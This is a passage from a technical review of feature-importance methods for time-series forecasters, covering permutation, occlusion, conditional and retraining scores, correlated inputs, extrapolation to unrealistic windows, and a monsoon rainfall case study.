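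Sood and Craven also applied TIME to a network that predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data. It identified 31 of 76 variables as important, almost always in the more recent hours. They then retrained the network on only those variables and hours. Its AUC was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for 20 networks trained on random selections of the same number of variables. This is good evidence that the selection kept most of the useful information. It does not show that the discarded variables were uninformative, because they may have duplicated the ones that remained.

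TIME requires regularly spaced sequences of equal length, and it can miss a variable that matters at two separate times, such as the last hour and the same hour yesterday. The formula for p also treats cases as interchangeable, an assumption that fits overlapping forecasting windows from one series less well than it fits largely separate hospital stays.

### Three kinds of spread

A permutation score would come out differently if the analyst repeated the work, and how differently depends on what changes:

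- **Another shuffle.** The forecaster and test windows stay the same, but the random order changes.
- **Another test period.** The forecaster stays the same, but it faces different weather or different customers.
- **Another training run.** A new random seed changes the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The resulting network may be just as accurate but rely on different inputs.

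The usual error bars show only the standard deviation over repeated shuffles. More repeats make the average over shuffles more precise, but they don't measure how much the importance scores would change with a different year or a different network.

The spread between shuffles can be misleadingly small, as the toy forecaster shows. With 1,000 test windows, the score for A has a standard deviation of about 0.035 between shuffles, and averaging ten shuffles reduces that to 0.011. But even the average over all possible shuffles has a standard deviation of about 0.042 between one set of 1,000 windows and another, which more shuffling cannot reduce. The toy forecaster is a fixed rule, so the example has to be changed to show variation from training. If an analyst refits the weights by least squares on a fresh sample of 1,000 windows each time, the expected score for A varies by about 0.11, because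 A and B are so similar that the data do not determine their separate weights precisely.

*Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) likewise found that the size of the test set contributed more variance than the number of shuffles. Choi and colleagues measured both sources by splitting the shuffles and, separately, the test windows in half and comparing the scores from the two halves, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one network on solar-power data, agreement was 0.95 between halves of the shuffles and 0.70 between halves of the test windows. On ETTh1, it was 0.89 for shuffles and 0.94 for windows, so neither source always contributes more variance.

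Random halves can still understate the difference between test periods, since both may come from the same wet summer. Scoring each month or year separately shows whether the ranking is stable over time. These blocks should be much longer than the input window, so that few windows span two of them.

Measuring the third kind of spread requires retraining. Feik and colleagues calculated their error bars from ten training runs, and Höhlein and colleagues reported the median and the middle half of the scores from 20 separately trained networks. Ewald and colleagues distinguish importance for one fitted model from importance for a learning procedure, which averages over models trained on different samples of the data. The software package *xplainfi* (2026) computes the first if the user supplies a trained model, and the second if the user supplies an untrained model and a resampling plan. For a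 forecaster, the plan should respect time order, so that no model trains on data from after its test windows.

### Monsoon rainfall in four Indian cities

*Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* (Ghosh, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applied both permutation importance and occlusion to neural forecasters. The networks took seven consecutive daily maps and predicted the next day's rainfall map for Bengaluru, Delhi, Kolkata or Mumbai. The maps came from a reanalysis, which combines observations with a weather model, and each had between 9 and 42 grid cells about 12 km apart. The data covered June to September, with 1998–2014 used for training, 2015–2017 for validation and 2018–2020 for testing, which gave 345 test windows per city.

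The researchers explained two types of network, FC-LSTM and ConvLSTM. Both process the days in sequence, but FC-LSTM flattens each day's map into a list, while ConvLSTM keeps neighbouring cells together. For each city, the researchers trained five networks of each type from different seeds and explained only the one of each type with the lowest validation error for city-average rainfall, giving eight networks in all.

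For permutation importance, they sorted the weather inputs into six groups: past rainfall, wind, humidity, cloud cover, surface pressure and evaporation. For each group, they shuffled whole seven-day blocks between test windows, keeping the order of days and the arrangement of cells, and repeated this five times. Because the data covered only the monsoon season, a shuffle could not bring in January values, but it could still put peak-season readings into an early June window.

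The first occlusion test replaced all the weather inputs for one day at a time with the training median for each cell and variable. The second occluded single grid cells across all seven days, using only test days with high rainfall. The table gives the rise in RMSE for city-average rainfall, in millimetres per day. The ± values are standard deviations over the five shuffles.

| City | Network | Top group | Rise when shuffled | Rise when latest day occluded | Largest rise from one cell |
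|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | FC-LSTM | Wind | 0.63 ± 0.07 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Bengaluru | ConvLSTM | Wind | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 1.24 | 0.07 |
| Delhi | FC-LSTM | Past rainfall | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 2.07 | 0.39 |
| Delhi | ConvLSTM | Past rainfall | 0.53 ± 0.07 | 1.34 | 0.14 |
| Kolkata | FC-LSTM | Surface pressure | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 1.96 | 1.18 |
| Kolkata | ConvLSTM | Wind | 0.45 ± 0.27 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
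| Mumbai | FC-LSTM | Past rainfall | 3.60 ± 0.44 | 7.71 | 2.46 |
| Mumbai | ConvLSTM | Past rainfall | 5.79 ± 0.43 | 8.82 | 2.86 |

The latest day mattered most for all eight networks. In Bengaluru and Delhi, the earlier days made little difference, and occluding some of them slightly reduced the error. In Kolkata, occluding the day before the latest also raised the error, by 0.55 for FC-LSTM and 1.02 for ConvLSTM. The Mumbai networks were sensitive to the last three days.

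The two network types had the same top group in every city except Kolkata, where the evidence for a difference is weak. FC-LSTM's importance scores there were 0.57 for pressure and 0.46 for wind, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either score. ConvLSTM's score for wind varied by 0.27 between shuffles, more than half its average.

The study used both methods, but its results do not show whether they agree, because permutation scored groups of variables across all seven days and occlusion scored days or cells across all the variables. A direct comparison would have required occluding the same six groups or shuffling the same seven days.

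The researchers also trained networks without past rainfall. In Mumbai, including it reduced the average RMSE by 1.46 for FC-LSTM and 1.09 for ConvLSTM, which fits its high permutation scores. In Delhi, past rainfall had the highest permutation score of any group for the selected ConvLSTM, but ConvLSTMs trained without it were about as accurate as those trained with it.

High scores did not mean good forecasts either. In Delhi, neither network type predicted city-average rainfall as well as repeating the latest day's rainfall did. Both types also underestimated heavy rain in all four cities.

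Ghosh and colleagues warn that the ± values describe variation between shuffles, not between independently trained networks. The wind group contains three variables and each of the other groups only one, so its score does not measure importance per variable. Correlated inputs can share information or substitute for one another, and replacing values with the median may not produce a realistic seven-day sequence. Ghosh and colleagues ran no formal test of faithfulness and do not treat the scores as evidence of what causes rainfall. They also do not conclude that the older days are unnecessary, since they would have to retrain the forecasters on shorter windows to find out how many days the forecasters need.

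## What correlated inputs do to the scores

A forecaster's inputs are nearly always correlated. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, and developers often add smoothed copies of a variable, like B in the toy forecaster, which they compute from readings already in the window. Variables with little else in common may also follow the same seasonal cycle. If the season accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each of two variables that peak together, their correlation is 0.8, even when their daily departures from the seasonal norm are unrelated.

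Neighbouring lags share the most information. Suppose each hourly temperature, measured from its long-run mean, is 0.95 times the previous one plus independent noise. The readings on either side of a given hour then explain all but about 5 per cent of its variance. The latest reading has only one neighbour, so about 10 per cent of its variance is left unexplained. Some importance scores don't account for this shared information, while others depend almost entirely on the small unexplained part.

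### Two theorems for linear models

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove two theorems about linear models fitted by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. Write w for an input's weight and V for its variance. The first theorem, stated per window, is

permutation importance = 2 × w² × V

In the toy calculation for shuffling, the forecast shifts by w(x − x′), where x′ is the value from another window, and the squared difference between two separate draws averages 2V. The rise in error also includes the mean product of the original error and the shift, but this term averages to zero because least squares leaves errors uncorrelated with every input.

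The correlations between inputs appear nowhere in the result.

In the second theorem, the input x is the sum p + d, where p is the best linear prediction of x from the other inputs and d is the error of that prediction. U is the variance of d.

Conditional importance requires replacement values that are plausible given the other inputs. For a linear model this means keeping p and drawing a new leftover d′. One way, which *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) examines, is to regress the input on the others and shuffle the residuals. The forecast shifts by w(d − d′), and the same steps as before give

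conditional importance = 2 × w² × U

For retraining importance, the analyst fits a new model without the input. The old forecast contained wp + wd. Since p is a weighted sum of the other inputs, the new model can recover wp by adjusting their weights. It cannot recover wd, so

retraining importance = w² × U

Hooker and Mentch also consider retraining with a shuffled copy of the input left in the data. The printed theorem includes a factor of 2 for this variant, but the proof gives w² × U, the same as for dropping the input.

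Part of the pattern holds beyond linear models. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that under squared error, retraining importance is half of conditional importance whenever each model predicts the true average of the target given its inputs. (They include the factor of one half in their definition of conditional importance, so in their notation the two are equal.) The factor arises because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice that between one draw and the distribution's mean.

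Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated how correlation affects the true conditional scores in a ten-input model that Hooker and Mentch designed. When the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.9, the score of each fell from 0.167 to 0.033. The permutation importance of both inputs in the true model stays at 0.167, by the first theorem. Scores from flexible models can differ from the results of both theorems because shuffling forces the models to extrapolate (see the next section).

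The two kinds of score also disagree on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the finished model, but low when they shuffled it and then retrained. Month and season presumably supply much of the same information as temperature. Shared information between inputs could also explain the similar mismatch for past rainfall in Ghosh and colleagues' Delhi networks.

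### The toy forecaster under each score

In the toy forecaster, inputs A and B have a correlation of 0.9, so each explains 81% of the other's variance and leaves 19% unexplained. C is independent of both, so they explain none of its variance.

| Input | Weight | Variance | Variance the others cannot predict | Permutation | Conditional | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.720 | 0.137 | 0.068 |
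| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.180 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

B scores well above C on permutation importance but below C on the other two scores. If the correlation between A and B were 0.95, C would also score above A on those two, while the permutation scores would not change.

When the model is retrained without A, the best new rule is 0.84B + 0.2C. B's larger weight makes up for most of the loss of A, so the test error rises only from 0.500 to 0.568. The original model gives the same forecasts if A is replaced with 0.9B, its predicted value given B. Retraining is therefore equivalent here to occlusion with a baseline that varies from window to window. Ordinary occlusion, which replaces A with its mean, gives A a score of w² × V, or 0.36.

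None of these single scores measures how much the error rises when both temperatures are removed. For occlusion, as shown earlier, the joint score is 0.774, while the separate scores add to only 0.45. The gap is far larger for retraining. The separate scores add to 0.086, but training on C alone, without either temperature, raises the error by the full 0.774, nine times as much.

Hooker and Mentch note that no single-input score in their paper is enough to recover the joint score. For example, if the correlation between A and B were −0.9 instead of 0.9, every number in the table would stay the same, because the formulas use only squares. But the two contributions would partly cancel, so the score for occluding both inputs would be 0.126 instead of 0.774.

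### What each score is evidence for

Claims about reliance, information and cause are separate, as the first section explained. Ewald and colleagues prove several results about what each score implies about information. The table combines these results with what the definitions imply about reliance, ignoring sampling error.

| Score | What a non-zero score shows | What may still be true when the score is zero |
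|---|---|---|
| Permutation or occlusion | The model relies on the input | The input carries information that the model does not use |
| Conditional | The model relies on the input, and the input adds information to the others | The model relies on an input that the others predict completely |
| Retraining, with the best possible models | The input adds information to the others | The model relies on the input, and the input is informative on its own |

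A conditional importance above zero supports the strongest conclusion, because the result about information holds for any fitted model. A low value is much harder to interpret. Du and colleagues describe the extreme case of two identical inputs, which both score zero whatever their weights, even if the forecast depends on nothing else.

Neither conditional nor retraining importance measures what an input reveals on its own. To measure this, Ewald and colleagues suggest training a model on that input alone and comparing it with a constant forecast. In the toy example, this reduces the error by 0.757 for A, 0.706 for B and 0.040 for C. They also give an example in which an input reveals nothing on its own but is informative alongside another. Two coins are tossed, and the target is whether they differ. Either coin alone is useless for predicting the target, but the two together determine it.

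Relative feature importance is an intermediate option, in which the analyst keeps an input's relationship with a chosen set of other inputs and breaks its relationship with the rest. For example, if the chosen set is the calendar, the analyst shuffles temperature only among windows from the same month and hour.

None of these scores establishes the causal claim. The documentation of *xplainfi*, which computes most of them, warns users of this explicitly.

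### The dispute over marginal and conditional scores

Permutation importance is a marginal score, meaning that it replaces an input without regard to the others. Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement is right, and most of the argument has been about Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey summarise the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer marginal replacement for almost all uses, arguing that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because marginal replacement evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

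The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can credit an input the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still credited it because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same objection with a model that takes two binary inputs and returns the first.

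The effect can be large. For example, the rule 0.87A + 0.2C is the best replacement for the toy forecaster when B is unavailable. In a window where A and B are both 1, temperature contributes 0.87 to the forecast. The conditional Shapley values assign 0.48 of this to A and 0.39 to B, although B is not in the rule. B receives credit because the calculation includes a step in which only B is known, and B predicts A well.

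Covert and colleagues give the most principled case for the conditional version. They treat the forecast from a subset of inputs as an estimate of the target given that subset. The only way to remove the other inputs that is consistent with the laws of probability is then to average the forecasts over the values those inputs could take given the ones that remain. Replacing an input with its mean roughly approximates this average by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. They accept that the conditional version can make unused inputs look important, and they think a marginal approach may be better for explaining how a model calculates its output. They also think crediting unused inputs can be useful, because it can expose a model that reconstructs a sensitive attribute from its correlates.

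Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they ranked the inputs to a loan-default model for each applicant and reset them to their means in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is weak evidence, because for a linear score the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from resetting an input to its mean, so the marginal ranking was bound to produce the faster fall.

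The second experiment used expression data for 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. Chen and colleagues fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only some members of a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. Part of this advantage came from how the lasso selects among near-duplicate genes. If a regression instead spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal ranking spreads credit over them too.

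The objection about unread inputs does not apply to conditional permutation importance, which changes one input and leaves the rest alone, so an input the model ignores always scores zero. However, the score is also low for inputs that the model reads but could have done without. The marginal score is therefore better for an analyst who wants to know what a forecaster will do if a pressure sensor drifts. An analyst who is deciding whether to keep paying for the sensor needs retraining importance, or conditional importance as a substitute that takes less computation. Du and colleagues likewise recommend conditional scores for selecting or acquiring inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, conclude that for measuring importance in a population, Shapley values take far more computation than retraining importance and offer little beyond it.

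Some users want shared information divided among the inputs that carry it, but no score in the toy table does this. Du and colleagues propose a method that converts the inputs into independent components, scores the components, and passes the scores back to the inputs. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, the method reduces to a formula that Genizi published in 1993. For the toy forecaster, the formula gives 0.413 to A, 0.361 to B and 0.040 to C, which add up to the forecast's variance of 0.814. The division depends on how the analyst constructs the components. With two identical inputs, Genizi's formula gives each input half of the signal, while another construction that Du and colleagues work through gives each input the whole signal.

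### Scoring correlated inputs as a group

Scoring A and B together is the simplest way to measure how much the forecaster depends on temperature in any form. The analyst can occlude the group, shuffle it as a block, or retrain the forecaster without it. Ewald and colleagues call the retraining method leave-one-group-out importance. The 672 numbers in an ETTh1 window form 225,456 pairs, so scoring every combination is impractical and the analyst has to choose the groups.

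It is safest to group inputs by how they were made. A smoothed temperature, for instance, belongs with the temperatures it averages. The analyst can also group inputs to suit a decision, for example by putting together all the variables from one weather station that might close. Where neither applies, the analyst can cluster inputs by their correlations in the training data.

Predicting each group from the inputs outside it is a useful check. If the prediction fails, marginal and conditional replacement are equivalent, so the choice between them doesn't matter. In the toy forecaster, C carries no information about A and B, so the pair scores 1.548 under both permutation and conditional importance, and 0.774 under both mean occlusion and retraining.

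Lags and seasons rarely pass this check. Any block of hours has an edge, and in the example at the start of this section, the readings on either side of it have a correlation of 0.95. Nearly all weather variables vary with the season, so grouping by correlation could put them all in one group. Shuffling within the same month and hour works better for seasons. Choosing the groups before computing any scores also helps, because almost any variable looks important when its group includes a strong one.

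A group score cannot show which member the model uses. The pair in the toy forecaster would have the same occlusion score, 0.774, if the weights on A and B were swapped. Scores for groups of different sizes are also hard to compare, because each additional independent input of equal weight adds to the total. Members can also cancel each other out. In the counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, the model outputs the difference between two identical inputs, and each input has a permutation importance of 2 but the pair scores zero. Zero is correct for the pair, since the output stays the same when the copies change together, but it does not show that the model would fail if one copy went wrong.

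### Effects that pass through intermediate lags

Lags can be correlated because earlier values affect later ones. Yesterday's temperature, for example, affects today's, so it can influence a forecast indirectly even if the forecaster uses only today's. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that common attribution methods cannot distinguish this indirect influence from a direct one.

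The argument uses a single variable with two lags, where the newer lag equals a constant times the older one plus noise. One forecaster reads only the newer lag, and another reads both. The paper defines the marginal influence of the older lag as the average absolute change in the expected forecast when only that lag's value is learned. This is above zero for both forecasters, since the older lag helps to predict the newer one. With suitable weights, the older lag has the same influence on both forecasts, so no threshold can separate the forecaster that reads it from the one that does not. The paper extends this conclusion to SHAP and several related methods.

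The algebra is correct, but neither occlusion nor permutation importance computes that quantity. Both hold the newer lag fixed while they change the older one. The table gives scores for the older lag when each lag has variance 1. In the first two rows, the correlation between the lags is 0.9. The third row is the paper's second scenario, in which one lag determines the other exactly. In this row, the two lags are identical.

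| Forecast | Marginal influence | Occlusion with the mean | Permutation | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| newer | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| newer − 1.8 × older | 0.72 | 3.24 | 6.48 | 1.23 |
| 1.5 × newer − 0.5 × older | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Occlusion and permutation importance easily distinguish the first two forecasters. In the paper's experiments, so do KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, two versions of SHAP that use marginal replacement. Both gave the older lag a score of 0.00 when the forecaster did not read it, and scores of 0.42 and 0.22 respectively when it did. These results contradict the paper's proof sketch, which concludes that marginal SHAP must credit the unread lag. A marginal influence of 0.72 correctly measures how much the older lag reveals about the forecast, but not how much the forecaster relies on that lag.

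In the second scenario, the lags are identical, so the third forecaster always gives the same output on real data as the first. Occlusion and permutation importance still assign the older lag a positive score. The paper counts this as a failure, on the principle that two models that agree on all realistic inputs should receive the same explanation. KernelSHAP and all four gradient methods in the experiments failed in the same way.

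Conditional importance gives correct scores in all three cases in the table when the analyst knows the exact distribution of the inputs. FIT, the more elaborate method from Tonekaboni and colleagues, and its successor WinIT did worse. Both approximate that distribution with a trained generator and replace readings with its samples. Both scored the older lag 0.00 even when the forecaster used it directly, so they avoided false credit but missed a real effect.

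The paper's standard also has a problem that the paper does not address. Under this standard, a lag is linked to the forecast only if the forecast still depends on that lag once all the other inputs are known. When the lags are identical, either one determines the forecast, so both fail this test. The forecaster that reads only the newer lag therefore has no links, just as the two identical inputs both score zero.

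For real data, the paper proposes testing a link that an explanation marks as absent by changing that input while holding the rest of the window fixed. The forecast should stay the same. Occlusion makes the same kind of change. The third forecaster would fail this test because its output moves when only the older lag changes, although the paper treats that link as absent. Whether its score of 0.25 or 0.50 is a mistake depends on whether the two lags could ever differ when the forecaster is in use, for instance after a sensor fault.

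## What unrealistic inputs do to the scores

When an analyst changes only one input, the altered window may combine values that never occur together. Such a window is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The network still returns a forecast, but its training did not determine what that forecast should be, so the importance score partly measures how the network happens to extrapolate.

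### Windows that could not occur

Suppose a forecaster takes each day's maximum and minimum temperature as inputs. Over the year the maximum averages 14 degrees and the minimum 6, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8. If the analyst shuffles the maximum across the year, about 24 per cent of the altered windows have a daily maximum below the daily minimum. Occluding the maximum with its mean also puts it below the minimum on the 16 per cent of days when the minimum is above 14.

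Occlusion can also create impossible shapes. Electricity demand rises every morning and falls every night, so replacing six hours of it with the mean puts a flat stretch in the daily cycle, usually with a jump at each end. A network that has learned to respond to jumps may react to these as well as to the missing readings.

In the toy forecaster, A and B differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.27 per cent of real windows. Shuffling A raises this to 34 per cent, and occlusion with the mean raises it to 18 per cent. The toy forecaster is linear, so it applies the same rule to these windows as to any others, but a network might not. For example, a network could match the toy forecaster whenever A and B are within 1.34 of each other, but forecast 2 units too high when they are further apart. Its test error would be 0.511, compared with 0.500 for the toy forecaster, so the two would look almost equally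 good on real data even though their importance scores would be very different.

| Input | Permutation, toy forecaster | Permutation, network | Mean occlusion, toy forecaster | Mean occlusion, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 2.08 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.18 | 1.54 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The network's scores correctly describe how it responds to mismatched temperatures, but they greatly overstate how much the true value depends on B. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) make a similar distinction in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. They call the study of one fixed model a "model audit", and direct their criticism at using a trained model's score to estimate the score the true relationship would give.

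### Which models inflate a correlated pair

Hooker and Mentch tested for this bias on simulated data in which the target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, input 6 had a weight of 0, and inputs 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every input was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version all ten were independent, and in the other, inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9. They simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 cases each and trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units. They then ranked the inputs by permutation importance on the training data.

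All three types of model ranked independent inputs by weight. When inputs 1 and 2 were correlated, the linear models kept the same ranking, as the theorem for linear models predicts. But the forests and neural networks ranked those two inputs above the others with a weight of 1, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2.

In another experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the pair's weights to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of cases, from 100 to 5,000. Larger datasets removed the inflation when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. In the strong case, the pair's average rank never fell below 5, although the correct rank was 4 (rank 1 is the least important input).

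The explanation for forests comes from a smaller example, where the target was input 1 plus noise and input 2 was irrelevant but correlated with input 1 at 0.9. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and forecasts each case as the average outcome of the training cases in its leaf. Few or no training cases have a high input 1 and a low input 2, so a leaf covering that combination mostly contains cases where both inputs are high or both are low. Suppose both inputs are 0.9 and the analyst changes input 2 to 0.1. The correct forecast is still 0.9, but if half the trees now average cases near 0.9 and half average cases near 0.1, the forest predicts 0.5 and the irrelevant input looks important. This only partly explains why both members of a relevant pair gain importance. Hooker and Mentch add that the two inputs together carry a stronger signal when they are correlated, so the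 trees split on them more often.

Neural networks don't average nearby cases in this way. The researchers trained 100 of them on the small example, and their forecasts varied much more in the empty corners than where there were data. Because of this variation, shuffling an input changes the forecast more, and since the changes are squared, they raise the score whether the forecast goes up or down.

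Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with different software and found inflation only in the forest. Their neural network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, while the forest's was 0.12. The network had probably learned something very close to the true linear rule, which also holds in the empty corners. Inflation therefore depends on the particular fitted network, and good accuracy on real data doesn't rule it out, as the invented network above shows.

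On the Boston Housing data (506 records with 13 inputs, used to predict house values), unrealistic inputs had the largest effect on the most accurate of the three models. This model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs, which can become very large when the pair has an unrealistic combination of values. In this model, the share of land zoned for large lots had a permutation importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values was 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffle to plausible values, the score fell to 0.72. Extrapolation had little effect on the forest on this data.

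The neural network's score for access to highways was about four times as high with unrestricted shuffling as with restricted shuffling. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation, because restricting the shuffle also means that an input's score no longer counts information it shares with other inputs. In the toy forecaster, which has no extrapolation error, this effect alone makes A's permutation importance more than five times its conditional importance.

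The same ambiguity affects Hooker and Mentch's bicycle-rental data from the previous section, where temperature lost its high rank once they retrained the forest. They warn that an analyst choosing inputs by permutation importance might have kept temperature instead of the year, and so harmed later analysis. Forecasts for impossible hours, such as a hot January night, may explain some of the drop in rank, besides the information that temperature shares with month and season. The true rule is unknown, so the comparison can't separate these two causes.

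### Detecting unrealistic windows

The easiest check is to count altered windows that break a known constraint, for example by having a maximum below the minimum or negative rainfall. Another is to compare the forecasts before and after the inputs are altered. In the housing regression, unrestricted shuffling gave the predictions a long tail of extreme values, which disappeared under restricted shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same problem in SHAP, which also evaluates the model on mixed inputs. For one house, the calculation included a predicted value of −1,000, on a scale where the average house was worth 22.5.

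*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a formal test for random forests. The test uses the fact that each tree's forecast comes only from the training cases in one leaf.

1. Add an input made of random numbers, independent of everything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one of the real inputs. For each altered case, compute the average distance to the training cases in its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random input. Its distances show what to expect when shuffling creates no unusual combinations.
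4. Compare the two distances for each case. To get a p-value, swap the labels "real" and "random" within pairs many times, and count how often the average difference is more extreme than the original one.

In simulations, the test gave p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two strongly correlated inputs, and median p-values well above 0.5 for independent inputs. It also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but far from independent. Inputs with a correlation of only 0.25 gave p-values mostly between about 0.3 and 0.75, and their permutation scores were barely inflated.

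Foote and Krizanc measured inflation against conditional importance, so their comparison also mixes the effects of extrapolation and shared information. TRIP measures only how far the altered cases are from the training data. A low p-value is a sign that the scores depend on extrapolation, but the extrapolation may still be correct, as it is for the toy forecaster.

The test also fails when there are many inputs, because all cases are then roughly the same distance apart. With 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for dependent inputs rose steadily as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250. For a dataset of 630 genes, the researchers first compressed the inputs into seven components. An analyst would have to adapt TRIP considerably to use it on a neural forecaster, because a 96-hour ETTh1 window has 672 inputs and a neural network has no leaves.

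Distances between whole sets of windows don't depend on the type of model. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real series with series in which they had replaced the readings an explanation marked as unimportant. One measure fits a smooth density to the real series and gives the log density of the altered ones, which is higher for more typical series. Another, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets as wholes and is near zero when they have the same distribution. The table shows results for two artificial datasets, one with a single variable and one with four.

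| Replacement | Log density, one variable | MMD, one variable | Log density, four variables | MMD, four variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −90.1 | 0.167 | −257.0 | 0.248 |
| Mean | −83.0 | 0.111 | −230.3 | 0.074 |
| Random draws from the data | −100.1 | 0.009 | −260.2 | 0.026 |
| Learned generator | −57.9 | 0.078 | −191.3 | 0.014 |

Random draws have the worst density on both datasets but the best MMD on the first. They preserve the overall spread of values but not their order in time, and this MMD may be more sensitive to the spread than to the order. An analyst who reported only MMD could conclude that random replacement was nearly harmless.

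To test whether the network's forecasts are unreliable on the altered windows, which these distances don't measure, the analyst can train several networks from different seeds and compare their forecasts on those windows, much as Hooker and Mentch did with their 100 networks. If the networks agree on real windows but not on altered ones, their scores depend on how each network extrapolates. Agreement on the altered windows is less informative, because networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

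### Restricting the replacement values

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to keep altered inputs close to the data. The simplest to explain starts from shuffling residuals, the conditional method described in the previous section. This can still give impossible values. If the other inputs predict 1 mm of rain and the shuffled residual is −4 mm, the altered window contains −3 mm. The researchers avoid this by converting the values to a normal scale first:

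1. Rank each input's values and replace them with the values of a standard normal distribution at the same ranks.
2. Predict the chosen input from the others on this scale, using a flexible regression, and record the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals between cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original units by rank, so that no value falls outside the observed range.
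5. Run the model on the altered cases and compute the rise in error.

The method assumes that the inputs are jointly normal after each is transformed to a normal scale, a condition called a Gaussian copula. If this holds, the altered cases have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. In the ten-input test, the scores nearly matched the true conditional values for the linear model and the neural network, and varied more for the forest. The method needs one extra regression per input, which adds little computation for ten inputs but a considerable amount for 672.

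The assumption fails for some common forecasting inputs. Developers often encode the hour of the day as a sine and a cosine, so that midnight is next to 1 a.m. Each cosine value usually corresponds to two sine values, one positive and one negative, which average to zero. The regression therefore predicts a sine of zero for every window, so the residual is the sine itself, and shuffling residuals is the same as ordinary shuffling. Most of the altered pairs then match no hour of the day.

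The second proposal uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs. Swapping any input with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues generate the copies on the same normal scale, so this method needs the same assumption. On the housing data, knockoffs reduced the score for large-lot zoning from about 220 to 54, while residual shuffling gave a score of 0.72. Under their theory, the two methods should give equal scores when the assumption holds, so the assumption probably fails for these data.

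The third proposal changes inputs only slightly and needs no model of them. It divides an input's range into intervals, moves each value to the two ends of its interval, and measures the difference between the two forecasts. It relies on short moves keeping the case realistic, and it requires two forecasts per case for each input.

One version of the score is half the average squared difference, so it depends on interval width. In the toy forecaster, A scores 0.045 with intervals 0.5 wide and 0.011 with intervals 0.25 wide. In the ten-input test, this version was far from the true values and ranked the inputs wrongly. Another version divides each difference by the interval's width before squaring, which removes this dependence for a linear model. It gave the correlated pair the same importance as the other inputs with a weight of 1. This matches the weights, but the score measures local sensitivity,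 not how much information the pair adds.

Retraining is another way to avoid the problem, because the new model is never evaluated on inputs unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues recommend replacing the input with values drawn to be consistent with the other inputs, then training a new model on the altered data. They call this essentially the gold standard. It assumes that the analyst can draw such values accurately, and it requires a model of the inputs and a new forecaster for every input scored. Like any retraining score, it can't show how the original network uses the input. Retraining with an ordinary shuffled copy takes less work, but Hooker and colleagues warn that adding a shuffled input can improve accuracy when the signal is weak.

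### Filling gaps with the model's own forecasts

A forecaster predicts each reading from earlier ones, so its own forecasts can serve as replacement values. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) score lags this way in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*. To remove yesterday's value, they replace it with the model's one-step forecast for yesterday and measure how much the error of today's forecast rises. They also compute a Shapley version of this score.

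In one simulated series, each value depended directly on the values one and three steps earlier, but not on the value two steps earlier. When applied to a neural network, the method gave lags 1 and 3 much higher scores than the other lags. On a nonlinear series with a 12-step cycle, it correctly identified lags 1, 12 and 13. Filling gaps with a linear regression on the other lags worked about as well as this method for simple linear series, but less well for nonlinear ones.

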